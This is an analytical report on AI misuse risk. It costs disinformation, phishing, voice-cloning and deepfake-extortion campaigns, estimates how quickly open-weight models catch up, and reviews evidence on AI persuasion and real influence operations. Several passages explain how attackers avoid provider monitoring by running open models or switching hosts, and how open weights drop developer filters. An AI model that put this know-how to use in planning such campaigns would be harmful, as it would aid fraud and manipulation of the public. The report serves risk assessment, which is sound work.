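Most of these estimates rest on data that end in 2025 or in July 2026, and businesses have paid much less for tokens since then. Phillips's *The AI boom has a new complication* (2026) reports two indexes. One, from the data company Silicon Data, peaked at $2.07 per million tokens in late May and had fallen below $1 by late October. The other, from the spending-management company Ramp, tracks what businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic and fell by 48% from its peak in late February. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that the average price in November was 39% below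 October's.

These indexes measure the average price of the tokens people buy, which is neither the fixed-capability price nor the frontier price. This average can fall even if no seller cuts prices. If buyers split their tokens equally between a model priced at $5 per million tokens and one priced at 50 cents, they pay an average of $2.75 per million. If they shift to buying four-fifths of their tokens from the cheaper model, the average falls to $1.40.

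Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports that frontier models' share of usage in Ramp's data fell from about 53% in early August to 45% by September. Phillips explains that the growing use of agents also lowers the average price, because an agent rereads much of the same text at each step and providers charge less for text they have already stored.

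But some prices really were cut. Individual models usually keep their prices, but OpenAI reduced the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, a fivefold fall in one step. Roytburg mentions this cut along with others that Anthropic announced in August. The timing may also explain why Zhu found no fall in early 2026. Zhu measured list prices and stopped in July, while OpenAI's average price in the Ramp data fell by 38% between 1 August and early September.

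According to a September headline in *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (Martindale, 2026), mid-tier models offer 90% of flagship capability for one-sixth of the cost. If businesses switching to these models find them good enough for much of their work, many fraudsters probably will too.

### Whether a shortage could reverse the fall

Prices could rise again if demand for tokens outgrew the supply of chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated how many tokens the world's newest Nvidia chips could have produced at the end of 2025 if all of them had been running Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model. It put supply at between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens a second, depending mainly on how much text the model had to process for each request, and demand at between 200 million and 4 billion. Supply was growing by about 3.4 times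 a year and demand by about 10 times.

Those ranges are wide, and Epoch AI calls the estimates highly uncertain. If the trends hold, it expects people who want the best models to pay more, while everyday users move to smaller ones. It also expects the smaller models to match today's frontier soon. Such a shortage would raise the price of frontier models, while the price of a fixed level of capability would keep falling, perhaps more slowly.

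TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, a news item based on figures from Silicon Data, reports that the price of renting an Nvidia B200 without a long contract rose 28% between May and November 2026. Rents for older chips rose less.

A 28% rise in rents over six months compounds to about 64% over a year. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a task to a third each year, the cost of the task would still fall by a factor of about 1.8. Rents would have to triple each year to cancel the improvement. But if algorithms improve only 1.5 times a year, the bottom of Tadepalli's range, the 2026 increase would make the same task slightly more expensive.

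Sellers may also be unable to keep prices so low. Token prices fell in 2026 while rents rose, and Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, concludes that the gap between what AI costs to provide and what customers pay is growing. An end to the price war between OpenAI and Anthropic could reverse some of the recent fall. That would matter most to attackers who buy from those companies and least to those who run a small model on their own machine.

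Other evidence suggests that the shortage is easing or will not last. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of servers, which is hard to reconcile with the Silicon Data figures unless the two cover different weeks or different parts of the market. *Ways to think about token pricing* argues that the early 2026 shortage came almost entirely from software development and that far more data centres are on the way. Supply has also grown faster than chip counts suggest. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* gives a November 2026 estimate that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

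Because the evidence is so divided, an assessor should record today's cost with its date, then estimate next year's cost assuming in turn a tenfold fall, a fivefold fall and no fall. If the bottleneck is the same in all three cases, the uncertainty about prices doesn't affect the judgement. If inference is the bottleneck only when prices stay flat, any safeguard that depends on the cost of inference may stop working within the year.

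## Checking whether attackers can run a capable model themselves

Attackers who run a model themselves avoid the monitoring that a company selling tokens can do. But "attackers can just use an open model" could mean that they rent a large open-weight model from a company that hosts it, run the same model on their own servers, or run a small open model on one consumer graphics card. An assessor should record which of these the pathway needs, because this determines who could notice the misuse and how long the attacker has to wait for a good enough model.

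### Renting, owning and running at home

The best open models are far too big for a home computer. In December 2026 the leading one was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It has 3 trillion parameters, according to Franzen (2026) in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. Epoch AI allows 0.54 bytes of memory per parameter for a model compressed to about four bits each, so the weights alone would need 1,620 gigabytes. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 32 gigabytes. Holding the weights would take 51 of these cards, which would cost about $125,000 at the 2025 price of just under $2,500 each.

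Renting access to the model is much cheaper than buying the hardware. According to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. The price of the cards would buy 12.5 billion output tokens, so few attackers would buy the hardware to save money, and those who did buy it would want privacy.

A company that hosts an open model can watch its customers and close their accounts, just as the seller of a closed model can. But once the weights are public, any company can offer the model, so an attacker who loses an account with one host can look for another that is less careful.

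An attacker can also rent bare chips and load the weights onto them. The cloud company sees who pays and how many chips they use, but usually doesn't see the prompts. It can still cut a customer off. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of Amazon's cloud business, which banned the social media site Parler after the attack on the US Capitol.

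A cloud company might not have long to act against an attacker who rents its chips to run a capable model. Kimi's weights would barely fit on 21 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At the $2 per chip-hour that Seger and colleagues used in 2023, renting those chips for a full day would cost about $1,000. An attacker who needs a few good answers could afford that, and the bill would look like that of a small company trying out a model.

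When attackers run a model on their own servers, nobody outside sees their prompts or how many tokens they use. The main trace is the purchase of the hardware, since an order for a few dozen data-centre chips is unusual enough that a seller or an export authority might ask questions. Attackers who work somewhere that already has the chips for other reasons don't leave that trace either.

The filters on the developer's own service don't come with the download either, so the only safeguards left are those trained into the model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests by the nonprofit SaferAI on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks, whereas the closed model Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark.

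A developer can also weaken a skill before release. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot did this to the model's ability to write working exploits. This kind of safeguard stays in place when an attacker runs the weights themselves, and it may be harder to undo than a refusal because the attacker would have to teach the model the skill again.

When an attacker runs a small model on one gaming card, even the purchase of the card isn't a warning sign, because so many people own one. The site that hosts the download can't do much to prevent misuse either. Puri describes DeepNude, a program released in 2019 that turned photographs of clothed people into fake nudes. People downloaded it more than 95,000 times in the first week, and copies appeared on other sites after the original page closed.

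An email provider, a social network or a bank may still notice the attack itself, however the attacker runs the model. For small models, services like these have to do nearly all the monitoring.

### How long open models take to catch up

An attacker who needs the newest abilities has to wait until an open model has them. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that this lag had averaged four months since January. For each day, its researchers took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. They compared models on an index that combines many benchmarks. This method favors open models because it counts a statistical near-tie as catching up. If the open model had to score strictly higher, the average lag would be six months.

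Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index and found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so an assessor should note the date of any figure. The other flagship models that Raschka mentions ranged from 71 days behind at release (Meta's Llama 3.1 405B) to 175 days (Amazon's Ergo).

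Both estimates probably understate the gap because they leave out unreleased closed models. Suppose a company's model has an ability for five months before the company releases it, and an open model matches it three months after the release. The measured lag is three months, but the company had the ability eight months before attackers could download it. That is useful warning time only if the company tells someone what its private model can do.

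Open models also tend to do worse on tests whose questions aren't public. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares results on 17 benchmarks and puts the lag at roughly 4 to 6 months on public ones and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Estimates of the lag also varied for Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. Raschka's index put it 95 days behind at release, and Interconnects' *Kimi K3* suggested three to five months. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed six months and expected the model to do better on benchmarks than in practice.

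The lag also varies by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its research, gives six to seven months for cyber tasks and about seven months for a test of furniture assembly from photographs. For an unfamiliar task, a sensible estimate is three to ten months.

### What fits on one consumer card

Those figures are for models of any size, and the leading ones need a rack of servers. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that open models that fit on a single top gaming graphics card matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The average lag was 6.3 months on a combined index, a little over seven months on each of two question-and-answer benchmarks, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. Epoch AI warns that small models are more likely to be tuned to specific benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer. The longer lag on LM Arena is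 consistent with that warning, although voters' preferences are an imperfect measure too.

The card's memory limits the size of the model it can run. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, or about 29.8 gibibytes. Epoch AI sets aside 2 gibibytes for overheads and 6.6 for the working memory a model needs to handle 8,000 tokens at once. The remaining 21 or so can hold about 40 billion parameters.

Reasoning models can need much more working memory. Epoch AI reports that some use an average of 20,000 tokens per answer, which would take up about 15 gibibytes and leave room for only around 25 billion parameters. An attacker who needs long reasoning therefore has to use a smaller model or accept worse or slower answers from a larger one, by compressing it further or moving part of it to the computer's ordinary memory.

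Epoch AI's list of research, which runs to the end of October 2026, has no newer estimate for consumer cards, so the 6-to-12-month figure is more than a year old. It's unclear whether the lag has since grown or shrunk. Small open models were improving faster than the frontier on LM Arena in 2025, but the average lag for open models in general has since grown from three months to four.

Puri has evidence on how quickly a fixed level of performance moves into smaller models. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, kept a public leaderboard of open models. Puri downloaded the results for more than 5,000 of them and averaged each model's scores on six benchmarks. The size needed for an average score of 35% fell about tenfold in a year. (The "size needed" on a given date was the 25th percentile among models above that score, so a quarter of them were smaller still.)

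Puri's paper is from January 2026, but Epoch AI notes that the leaderboard stopped in February 2025, so the tenfold fall is older than the paper's date suggests. A score of 35% was also modest, since the best model on the leaderboard scored 52%. The trend is good evidence about ordinary abilities, such as writing a plausible email, but much weaker evidence about abilities that only the newest models have.

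### Puri's simulated campaigns

Puri also estimated how much computing power four kinds of attack would need if attackers used small open models for generation. Each simulation started from a real case to keep the scale realistic.

| Campaign | Real case | What the models produce | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation botnet | 13,000 automated accounts that posted about 65,000 tweets about Brexit | 50,000–100,000 posts of 50–100 tokens | 15–30 days |
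| Spear-phishing (fraudulent emails tailored to their targets) | Ubiquiti Networks, which lost more than $46 million in 2015 | 2,500–25,000 emails of 100–500 tokens, and two images | 15–30 days |
| Voice cloning | Phone fraud that imitates someone the victim knows | One spoken reply to 2–10 seconds of the victim's speech | 1–2 seconds |
| Fake nude images for extortion | DeepNude | 75,000–150,000 images | 50–100 days |

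The calculation adds up the work for every output and divides it by the time available:

speed needed = (work for images + work for text + work for producing speech + work for transcribing speech) ÷ time allowed

Puri did this once for arithmetic and once for moving data in and out of memory, since either can limit a chip's speed. The figures for work per output came mostly from measurements on an Nvidia V100 running models such as Mistral 7B for text and Stable Diffusion XL for images.

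Puri then repeated the calculation many times, drawing the inputs at random from the ranges in the table and varying the language model's size from 2 billion to 30 billion parameters. Puri multiplied the upper estimates by ten to allow for work the simulation left out, such as researching a victim or reasoning before answering, and divided the lower estimates by ten to allow for more efficient software.

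A single V100 or an Apple M2 Ultra, a desktop chip, could cover much of the estimated range for each of the four campaigns. The ten V100s mentioned earlier exceeded even the inflated upper estimates, and they cost a few thousand dollars on eBay when Puri wrote the paper.

The botnet's 50,000 to 100,000 posts, at 50 to 100 tokens each, add up to between 2.5 million and 10 million tokens. Even 10 million tokens in 15 days is fewer than eight tokens a second, which is not much faster than a person reads.

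Those posts would cost between $25 and $100 at Kimi K3.1 Pro's output price. If each request included 150 tokens of instructions, the length Puri assumed when measuring the models, the input would add $15 to $30. The whole campaign would cost between $40 and $130 with the best open model available, or $400 to $1,300 with Puri's tenfold allowance. The posts alone would cost between 30 cents and $1.20 at the December 2024 price of the small model Phi 4, which was 12 cents per million tokens.

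A host would also struggle to spot this campaign by its volume. Epoch AI's lowest estimate of world demand at the end of 2025 was 200 million output tokens a second. At that rate, all the botnet's posts together would amount to a twentieth of a second of world demand.

### Weak points in the simulation

The simulation assumes that a model with under 30 billion parameters is good enough. For political posts, Puri has fairly direct support from an experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues. Models in it as small as 7 billion parameters were more persuasive than a human control group and matched many larger models. The support for phishing is less direct, because the study Puri cites tested Claude 3.5, a closed model. Puri argues that open models of under 32 billion parameters have since overtaken it on LM Arena. But LM Arena ranks models by which answers people prefer, and a higher-ranked model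 may not be any better at deceiving an employee.

Puri measured old models, but their age matters less than it might seem because a newer model of the same size needs about as much computation per token. Attackers now get much better text for the same computation. Mistral 7B, from 2023, scored 18% on the GPQA-Diamond science questions, which is worse than guessing. In Epoch AI's data, a Qwen model with about 30 billion parameters scored 71% in July 2025.

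The exception is a model that reasons at length. Using 20,000 tokens on each of 100,000 posts would take 2 billion tokens, which would cost $20,000 at Kimi's price. That is far beyond Puri's tenfold allowance, though a short post seems unlikely to need so much reasoning.

Unlike the other three estimates, the one for voice cloning covers a single reply in one conversation, so it gives the hardware needed for one call at a time. A gang that wanted to hold a thousand conversations at once would need roughly a thousand times as much hardware. Ten V100s are therefore enough for a voice-cloning fraud, but not necessarily for a large campaign.

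The simulation also leaves out everything except generation. The Brexit botnet had 13,000 accounts, and Puri doesn't include the cost of creating them or keeping them from being banned. If each account cost only ten cents (an invented figure), they would cost $1,300 in total, ten times the maximum cost of the text before the tenfold allowance. In the phishing simulation, the attacker already controls the corporate email accounts that the fraud depends on, but getting into those accounts could be the hardest part for a real attacker.

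Puri chose the Brexit botnet because it was "thought to have influenced the outcome of a major geopolitical event". The evidence for that influence is thin. The cited study by Bruno and colleagues concerns automated accounts "during the UK election", according to its title, but the Brexit vote was a referendum. Bastos and Mercea's study, the source of the 13,000-account count, looked at how the bots tweeted and how their messages spread, which can't show whether they changed any votes. The simulation shows that a small model could produce as many posts as the botnet did, but it doesn't show whether that many posts can sway a vote.

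Puri's comparison with ordinary uses of AI has a more basic problem. Puri concludes that each of five business and research workloads needs more computing power than any of the campaigns. But a language model does roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so the botnet's posts would take between 10¹⁶ operations (with the smallest model and the fewest tokens) and 6 × 10¹⁷ (with the largest model and the most tokens). Puri's own estimates for the five workloads are:

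| Workload | Operations |
|---|---|
| Transcribing calls for eight hours at a 20-seat call centre | 10¹³–10¹⁴ |
| Screening emails for eight hours at a 1,000-person organisation | 10¹⁴–10¹⁵ |
| Recognising objects during four hours of autonomous driving | 10¹⁶–10¹⁷ |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 10¹⁷–10¹⁸ |
| Training a recommendation engine once | 10¹⁸–10¹⁹ |

The two office workloads are smaller than the botnet, and only the recommendation engine is clearly larger. Puri's email estimate of 800,000 tokens also contains an arithmetic error. A thousand employees with 100 emails each, at 100 tokens per email, comes to 10 million tokens. The corrected workload is about 10¹⁶ operations, the same size as the smallest version of the botnet.

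Puri says the money for a single biomedical experiment could pay for hundreds of millions of pieces of content. That figure needs a similar adjustment, because a "piece" can be a single token. At 50 to 100 tokens per post, 250 million tokens would make 2.5 to 5 million posts, which is still many times more than the botnet needed.

Puri's broader point still holds after these corrections. The office workloads cover one working day, while the botnet runs for weeks. Over 20 working days, the corrected email screening would take about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, well within the botnet's range. A regulator who looked only at computing power couldn't tell the botnet from the company's spam filter, though limits on computing power might still have some effect on far larger campaigns.

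### Whether the leaders' advantage matters

The lag figures and Puri's trend describe the recent past. Two theoretical papers on what happens as AI gets cheaper seem to reach opposite conclusions.

Pilz and colleagues argue that capabilities spread while the leaders stay ahead. When training becomes more efficient, a given level of performance costs less, so more people can afford it (the access effect), and a given budget buys better performance (the performance effect). If a dangerous ability appears once a model reaches a certain level, the biggest developer gets there first, then a smaller company, and eventually an individual. By then the biggest developer has moved well beyond that level. Its lead can grow, because the largest developers increase their spending faster than everyone else.

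Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, expect the lead to shrink because of diminishing returns to computing power. They measure performance by loss, which is how badly a model predicts text. Loss has a floor that more computing power can't get below. In the formula they use, ten times as much computing power removes only about 30% of the loss above that floor.

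They compare a leading developer, whose spending on training grows about 3.6 times a year, with someone who only ever spends $1,000. Better chips and algorithms help both. With their main assumptions, the gap is widest after about 3.3 years and less than half as wide by year ten. The gap closes sooner for someone who only wants to run models on a fixed budget, because they can eventually afford to run the largest one.

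That last result assumes that running a model of a given quality gets nine times cheaper each year, which is near the top of the 5- to 10-fold range that Gundlach and Lynch later measured with other colleagues. The paper's evidence is also mixed. Among models that cost between 50 cents and $1 per million tokens, the best had been catching up with the overall leader on a broad knowledge test, but when the researchers compared models by size, the gap seemed constant or growing.

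An assessor doesn't have to decide who is right if the harm has a fixed capability threshold. Suppose an attacker needs a model that can write a convincing post or explain a particular laboratory step. Once they can run such a model, it doesn't matter to them whether the leading model is slightly or vastly better. The assessor needs to know when the models available to attackers will cross the threshold, and both papers expect those models to keep improving. The access effect is the useful idea for this purpose.

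The size of the gap does matter when attackers and defenders compete directly, as spammers do with the makers of spam filters. Gundlach and colleagues accept that their conclusion may not hold in such cases, because a small advantage can decide who wins. Pilz and colleagues point out that a large gap can also help defenders, who might use a stronger model to find and fix software flaws before attackers with weaker models exploit them. Puri's comparison of bioweapons with vaccines suggests that a large gap helps defenders less in biology.

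Open weights also make the access effect much faster. The basic model that Pilz and colleagues use assumes that people have only the models they can train themselves, in which case an individual might wait many years for training costs to fall far enough. When a developer publishes the weights of a large model, the individual gets the benefit of that training budget at once. The wait is then closer to the capability lag:

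date attackers can run it = date a closed model first crosses the threshold + capability lag

Suppose a closed model first crosses the threshold in January 2027. Lags on public benchmarks suggest that a large open model would follow between May and July, while lags on private benchmarks suggest September to November. A model that fits on one gaming graphics card might follow between July 2027 and January 2028, or later if its benchmark scores overstate its ability.

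The starting date should come from a test on the attacker's actual task, since a general index can't show when a model crosses a particular threshold. It makes sense to run the same test on the best small open model first, because if that model passes, the attacker doesn't have to wait. Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that small models passed some time ago for short political posts.

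## Judging influence operations

An influence operation is a covert attempt to shift public opinion or a political outcome. Working backwards from the harm gives a misuse pathway with four steps. People have to change their minds, a message has to reach them, an account that the platform hasn't removed has to post it, and someone or something has to write it. Small open models can now do the writing, at least for short posts. The assessor needs to know whether writing was ever the bottleneck, or whether the operation depends more on accounts, reach or persuasion.

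### What the text cost in 2023

In 2023 it wasn't obvious that language models would save propagandists money, because human writers are paid little. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, estimated what those writers cost from job advertisements and press reports, mostly about Russia's Internet Research Agency. Its writers and those of a related group earned $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and wrote 5 to 25 posts an hour, so a post cost about 44 cents on average. A model could write a 40-token post for 0.06 to 2.4 cents.

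Musser assumed that a person would still check every draft, so the comparison depends on how fast that person works:

cost per usable post = (wage ÷ (speed-up × posts per hour) + inference per draft) ÷ share of drafts that are usable

The speed-up is how many times faster someone can prompt for a draft and review it than write a post from scratch. Musser had no data on propagandists and used a range of 2 to 10, based on studies of programmers who use AI. Inference costs so little that the result depends almost entirely on labour costs. A reviewer who works six times as fast as a writer can throw away five drafts out of six and still break even. Across the range of assumptions, using a model began to save money once about 25% of its drafts were usable (95% interval 12% to 51%).

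For a campaign of 10 million posts and a model whose drafts were usable 75% of the time, the saving was about $3 million, out of the roughly $4.4 million it would cost to write every post by hand. Most of the remaining cost was reviewers' pay. At Kimi K3.1 Pro's prices, with 150 tokens of instructions per draft, inference would now cost about $9,000, while the reviewers would still cost about $1.2 million.

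Cheaper tokens therefore make little difference to this operation, but a more reliable model could make a large difference. If its drafts are good enough to post unread, the operator also saves the $1.2 million. Musser thought full automation might already suit campaigns that only try to distract people, since the quality of each post hardly matters in them.

Musser's estimates cover only the cost of writing the posts. Musser acknowledges that maintaining a large network of fake accounts often costs more. The wage figures come from a handful of reports about one country.

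### Why monitoring costs a propagandist so little

Musser also asked how much a company could raise a propagandist's costs by monitoring its customers and closing suspicious accounts. Each time the company catches a draft, a worker spends between half an hour and two hours regaining access, which costs the propagandist about $7 on average. If the only alternative is writing by hand, the company would have to catch about 4% of drafts to make the propagandist give up a model that produces usable drafts 75% of the time.

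An open model gives the propagandist something else to fall back on. Suppose that 70% of the open model's drafts are usable, against 75% for the closed one. Ten million posts then take about 14.3 million drafts instead of 13.3 million. At about ten cents for each extra draft, switching costs roughly $96,000. Monitoring can't cost the propagandist more than that, however good it becomes, because they would switch first. (Musser's summary gives $740,000 for this case, but that doesn't follow from the paper's own formula. Elsewhere Musser puts the maximum below $250,000 when the open model is 90% as reliable and both models produce usable drafts more than half the time.)

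According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert operation against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The same user later asked it to edit status reports suggesting that the operation had gone ahead without its help. The wider effort used models, especially Chinese ones, that the operators ran on their own equipment.

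Monitoring also had a benefit in this case that Musser's formula doesn't include. The refusal apparently didn't stop the operation, but the status reports let OpenAI see how the operation worked and then look for traces of it online.

Propagandists don't always choose the cheapest tool. Musser estimated that if a closed model's owner caught 0.1% of drafts, someone who could tune an equally good open model for $600 would prefer the open one for any campaign above about 130,000 posts. Smaller operations may find the closed model more convenient, and larger ones may stay with it out of habit. This may partly explain why OpenAI keeps finding influence operations that use its models.

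### How far a message moves people

Puri's support for using small models comes from an experiment that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) describe in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, published in PNAS in 2025. They asked 25,982 American adults how far they agreed with one of ten policy positions. Some first read a message of 150 to 250 words supporting the position, written by one of 24 language models or by human researchers. A control group read nothing. A message from a model of average size, about 38 billion parameters, raised agreement by 5.8 percentage points.

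Larger models were more persuasive, but with sharply diminishing returns. Each tenfold increase in size added about 2.9 points, so going from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters helped as much as going from 70 billion to 700 billion. Qwen1.5-7B, with only 7 billion parameters, was not significantly less persuasive than Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo, the leading models at the time. None of the models significantly outperformed the human writers.

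Qwen1.5-7B performed better than its size suggests. The study's trend line puts a typical 7-billion-parameter model nearly five points behind one with 300 billion, so in 2024 an attacker had to choose a small model with some care. That choice is probably easier now. The larger models' advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic, which the best ones already did every time. A newer small model that does the same should gain little from being bigger, at least for a single message.

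In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Science, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that a conversation is more persuasive than a message. In their three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models, for about nine minutes on average. Talking with GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points further, or 41% more, than reading a 200-word message it had written. For GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.6 points, or 52%. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

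The study also found that Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, could match the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg says that people can fine-tune very small, widely available models to be as persuasive as massive proprietary ones.

Training the small model to imitate successful conversations made no significant difference. Its effect rose from about 6 points to about 9 when it wrote at least 12 possible replies at every turn and a second model picked the one most likely to persuade. The second model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained through OpenAI's service on 56,283 earlier conversations. An attacker who wanted the larger effect without using OpenAI would need an open substitute and a similar set of conversations to train it on, but could get the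 6-point effect without either.

Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added only about 0.4 points. Telling the model to use facts and evidence worked much better, though the most persuasive models also made more false claims when they did this.

AI's persuasive advantage over people seems to depend on how much it can say. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points. Against debaters who had since had extra coaching, the advantage disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to messages of about 50 words and made it wait about a minute and a half before each reply. An operation that posts short comments on a social network faces a similar length limit, so its comments may be no more persuasive than a skilled person's.

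The effects also fade. When the researchers contacted people again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

Most of these experiments measured opinions on policy, where many people don't have firm views. Voters may be harder to move on a candidate they already know. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, describe an experiment in which a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her after about six minutes.

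### The cost of getting people to listen

The people in these experiments had agreed to take part, and most were paid. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate what a real campaign would have to spend to get the same attention. In their survey experiments, with 10,417 people, talking to a chatbot changed opinions about as much as watching a persuasive video. In the experiment where they measured opinions again after five weeks, about 5 points of the effect remained.

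They then advertised a chatbot on Meta. Advertisements costing $199.74 produced 55 conversations, so each conversation cost $3.68, including about five cents for inference. They also tried offering people $1 to talk and recruiting from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money. The table compares these methods with YouTube advertisements that viewers can't skip. It includes a second estimate for the advertisements, based on the median answer in the researchers' survey of experts.

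| Method | Cost per contact | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per vote gained | Votes within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video advertisement, lowest expert estimate | 5 cents | 0.05 points | $100 | 21,000 |
| Video advertisement, median expert estimate | 5 cents | 0.7 points | about $7 | about 294,000 |
| Chatbot, unpaid, through Meta | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 | no estimate |
| Chatbot, $1 payment, through Meta | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 | 57,000 |
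| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 | 5,500 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that a chatbot may be cheaper than advertising but is harder to use at scale. The cost claim depends on an uneven comparison. They assumed that a video would keep only 1% of its survey effect in real life, the lowest of 12 experts' estimates, but that a chatbot would keep all of its effect. The median expert expected a video to keep 14%, and on that assumption advertising is several times cheaper than any of the chatbots.

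Inference makes up about 1% to 2% of the cost in every chatbot row. A vote gained through the unpaid Meta advertisements costs about $74, and it would cost about $73 if inference were free or about $83 if inference cost ten times as much.

A covert operator may be able to get attention without paying for it by joining existing arguments. Researchers at the University of Zurich did this between November 2024 and March 2025, when they ran undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses the comments those accounts posted. But people go to that forum to have their views challenged, so the experiment is weak evidence of how many people elsewhere would stay in a long political conversation with a stranger.

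### What real operations have achieved

States were producing propaganda on a large scale before they had language models. *Manufactured Divisiveness* (2026) studies seven campaigns from Twitter's archive of state-linked activity, which together posted 25.08 million tweets from 8,275 accounts, or about 3,000 per account. At 40 tokens per tweet, Kimi K3.1 Pro could write that many for about $10,000, plus about $7,500 for the instructions. A government could easily afford this, but the operators had already produced that volume without the model.

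Posting a large volume of content doesn't guarantee an audience. In the Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter operation, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, as Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) note in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*.

OpenAI found a similarly uneven pattern in operations that used its models. In one it calls Fish Food, some AI-generated posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none. OpenAI thinks the popularity of the accounts that posted them was probably a main reason. The same models wrote both the successful and unsuccessful posts, so better text can't explain a difference that large.

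*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that this is generally true. Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely even tens of times as persuasive as average ones. Consistent with this, the researchers in the Science study estimated that combining every technique they had tried would raise the effect of a conversation from 9.4 points to 15.9, or 1.7 times as much.

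The Chinese operation against the prime minister was part of a much larger effort with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts on scores of platforms. If those numbers are roughly right, there were perhaps ten fake accounts per staff member. Some of the staff will have had other jobs, but the operation seems to have needed a lot of people even though it had its own models.

More recent cases show operators using AI for other steps. In OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), accounts that wrote posts for invented American and Chinese immigrant personas also asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described Russian accounts promoting the International Burke Institute, which calls itself an expert community based in Israel. An institute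 with a respectable name can make ordinary text more credible than it would be coming from an unknown account.

Independent researchers have found AI-generated material too. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) examines articles from Storm-1516, a pro-Russian operation that spreads much of its material through CopyCop, a network of news-style websites. Some articles still contained parts of the prompts, and many repeated the same wording. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) reports that Iranian state actors flooded social media with AI-generated images and video during the 2025–2026 conflict with the United States and Israel.

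These cases are better evidence of how much the operations produced than of how much they influenced people. View counts don't measure whether anyone's opinion changed. OpenAI's reports also cover only operators who used its models and got caught, so they would miss an operation that runs its own model and manages its accounts well. The known cases may therefore make influence operations look less effective than they are.

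### Whether swarms change the answer

In a 2026 article in Science, Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI could remove the limits that held back the Internet Research Agency. They expect swarms of AI agents that keep their own identities and memories, work towards a shared goal while varying what they write, and adapt to people's reactions. The agents would need little human supervision and could work across several platforms.

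The argument is strongest for steps other than writing. Platforms often find fake accounts by looking for ones that behave too much alike, and agents with different habits and writing styles would be harder to catch. Agents could also study a community, gain followers there, and like one another's posts to seem more popular. People tend to take their idea of what is normal from those around them, so a thousand apparently independent voices might influence them in a way that a single argument can't. Experiments with one chatbot don't test for this.

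Simon, Altay and Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fears about the impact of generative AI on misinformation are overblown* summarises their case. They argued that better models do little to improve the systems that target messages at particular users, and that personalising messages has limited effects because most recipients don't pay attention to them. They added that more polished text can even make misinformation seem less authentic. Simon and Altay later reached the same view about elections in *Generative AI and elections*.

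Their doubts about personalisation have held up well, given the gain of only 0.4 points in the Science study. They also considered it unproven that AI would produce more persuasive content, but AI has since beaten expert debaters in long written conversations. That result doesn't answer their objection about attention. The Science study itself describes people's willingness to have such conversations outside a survey as a critical bottleneck.

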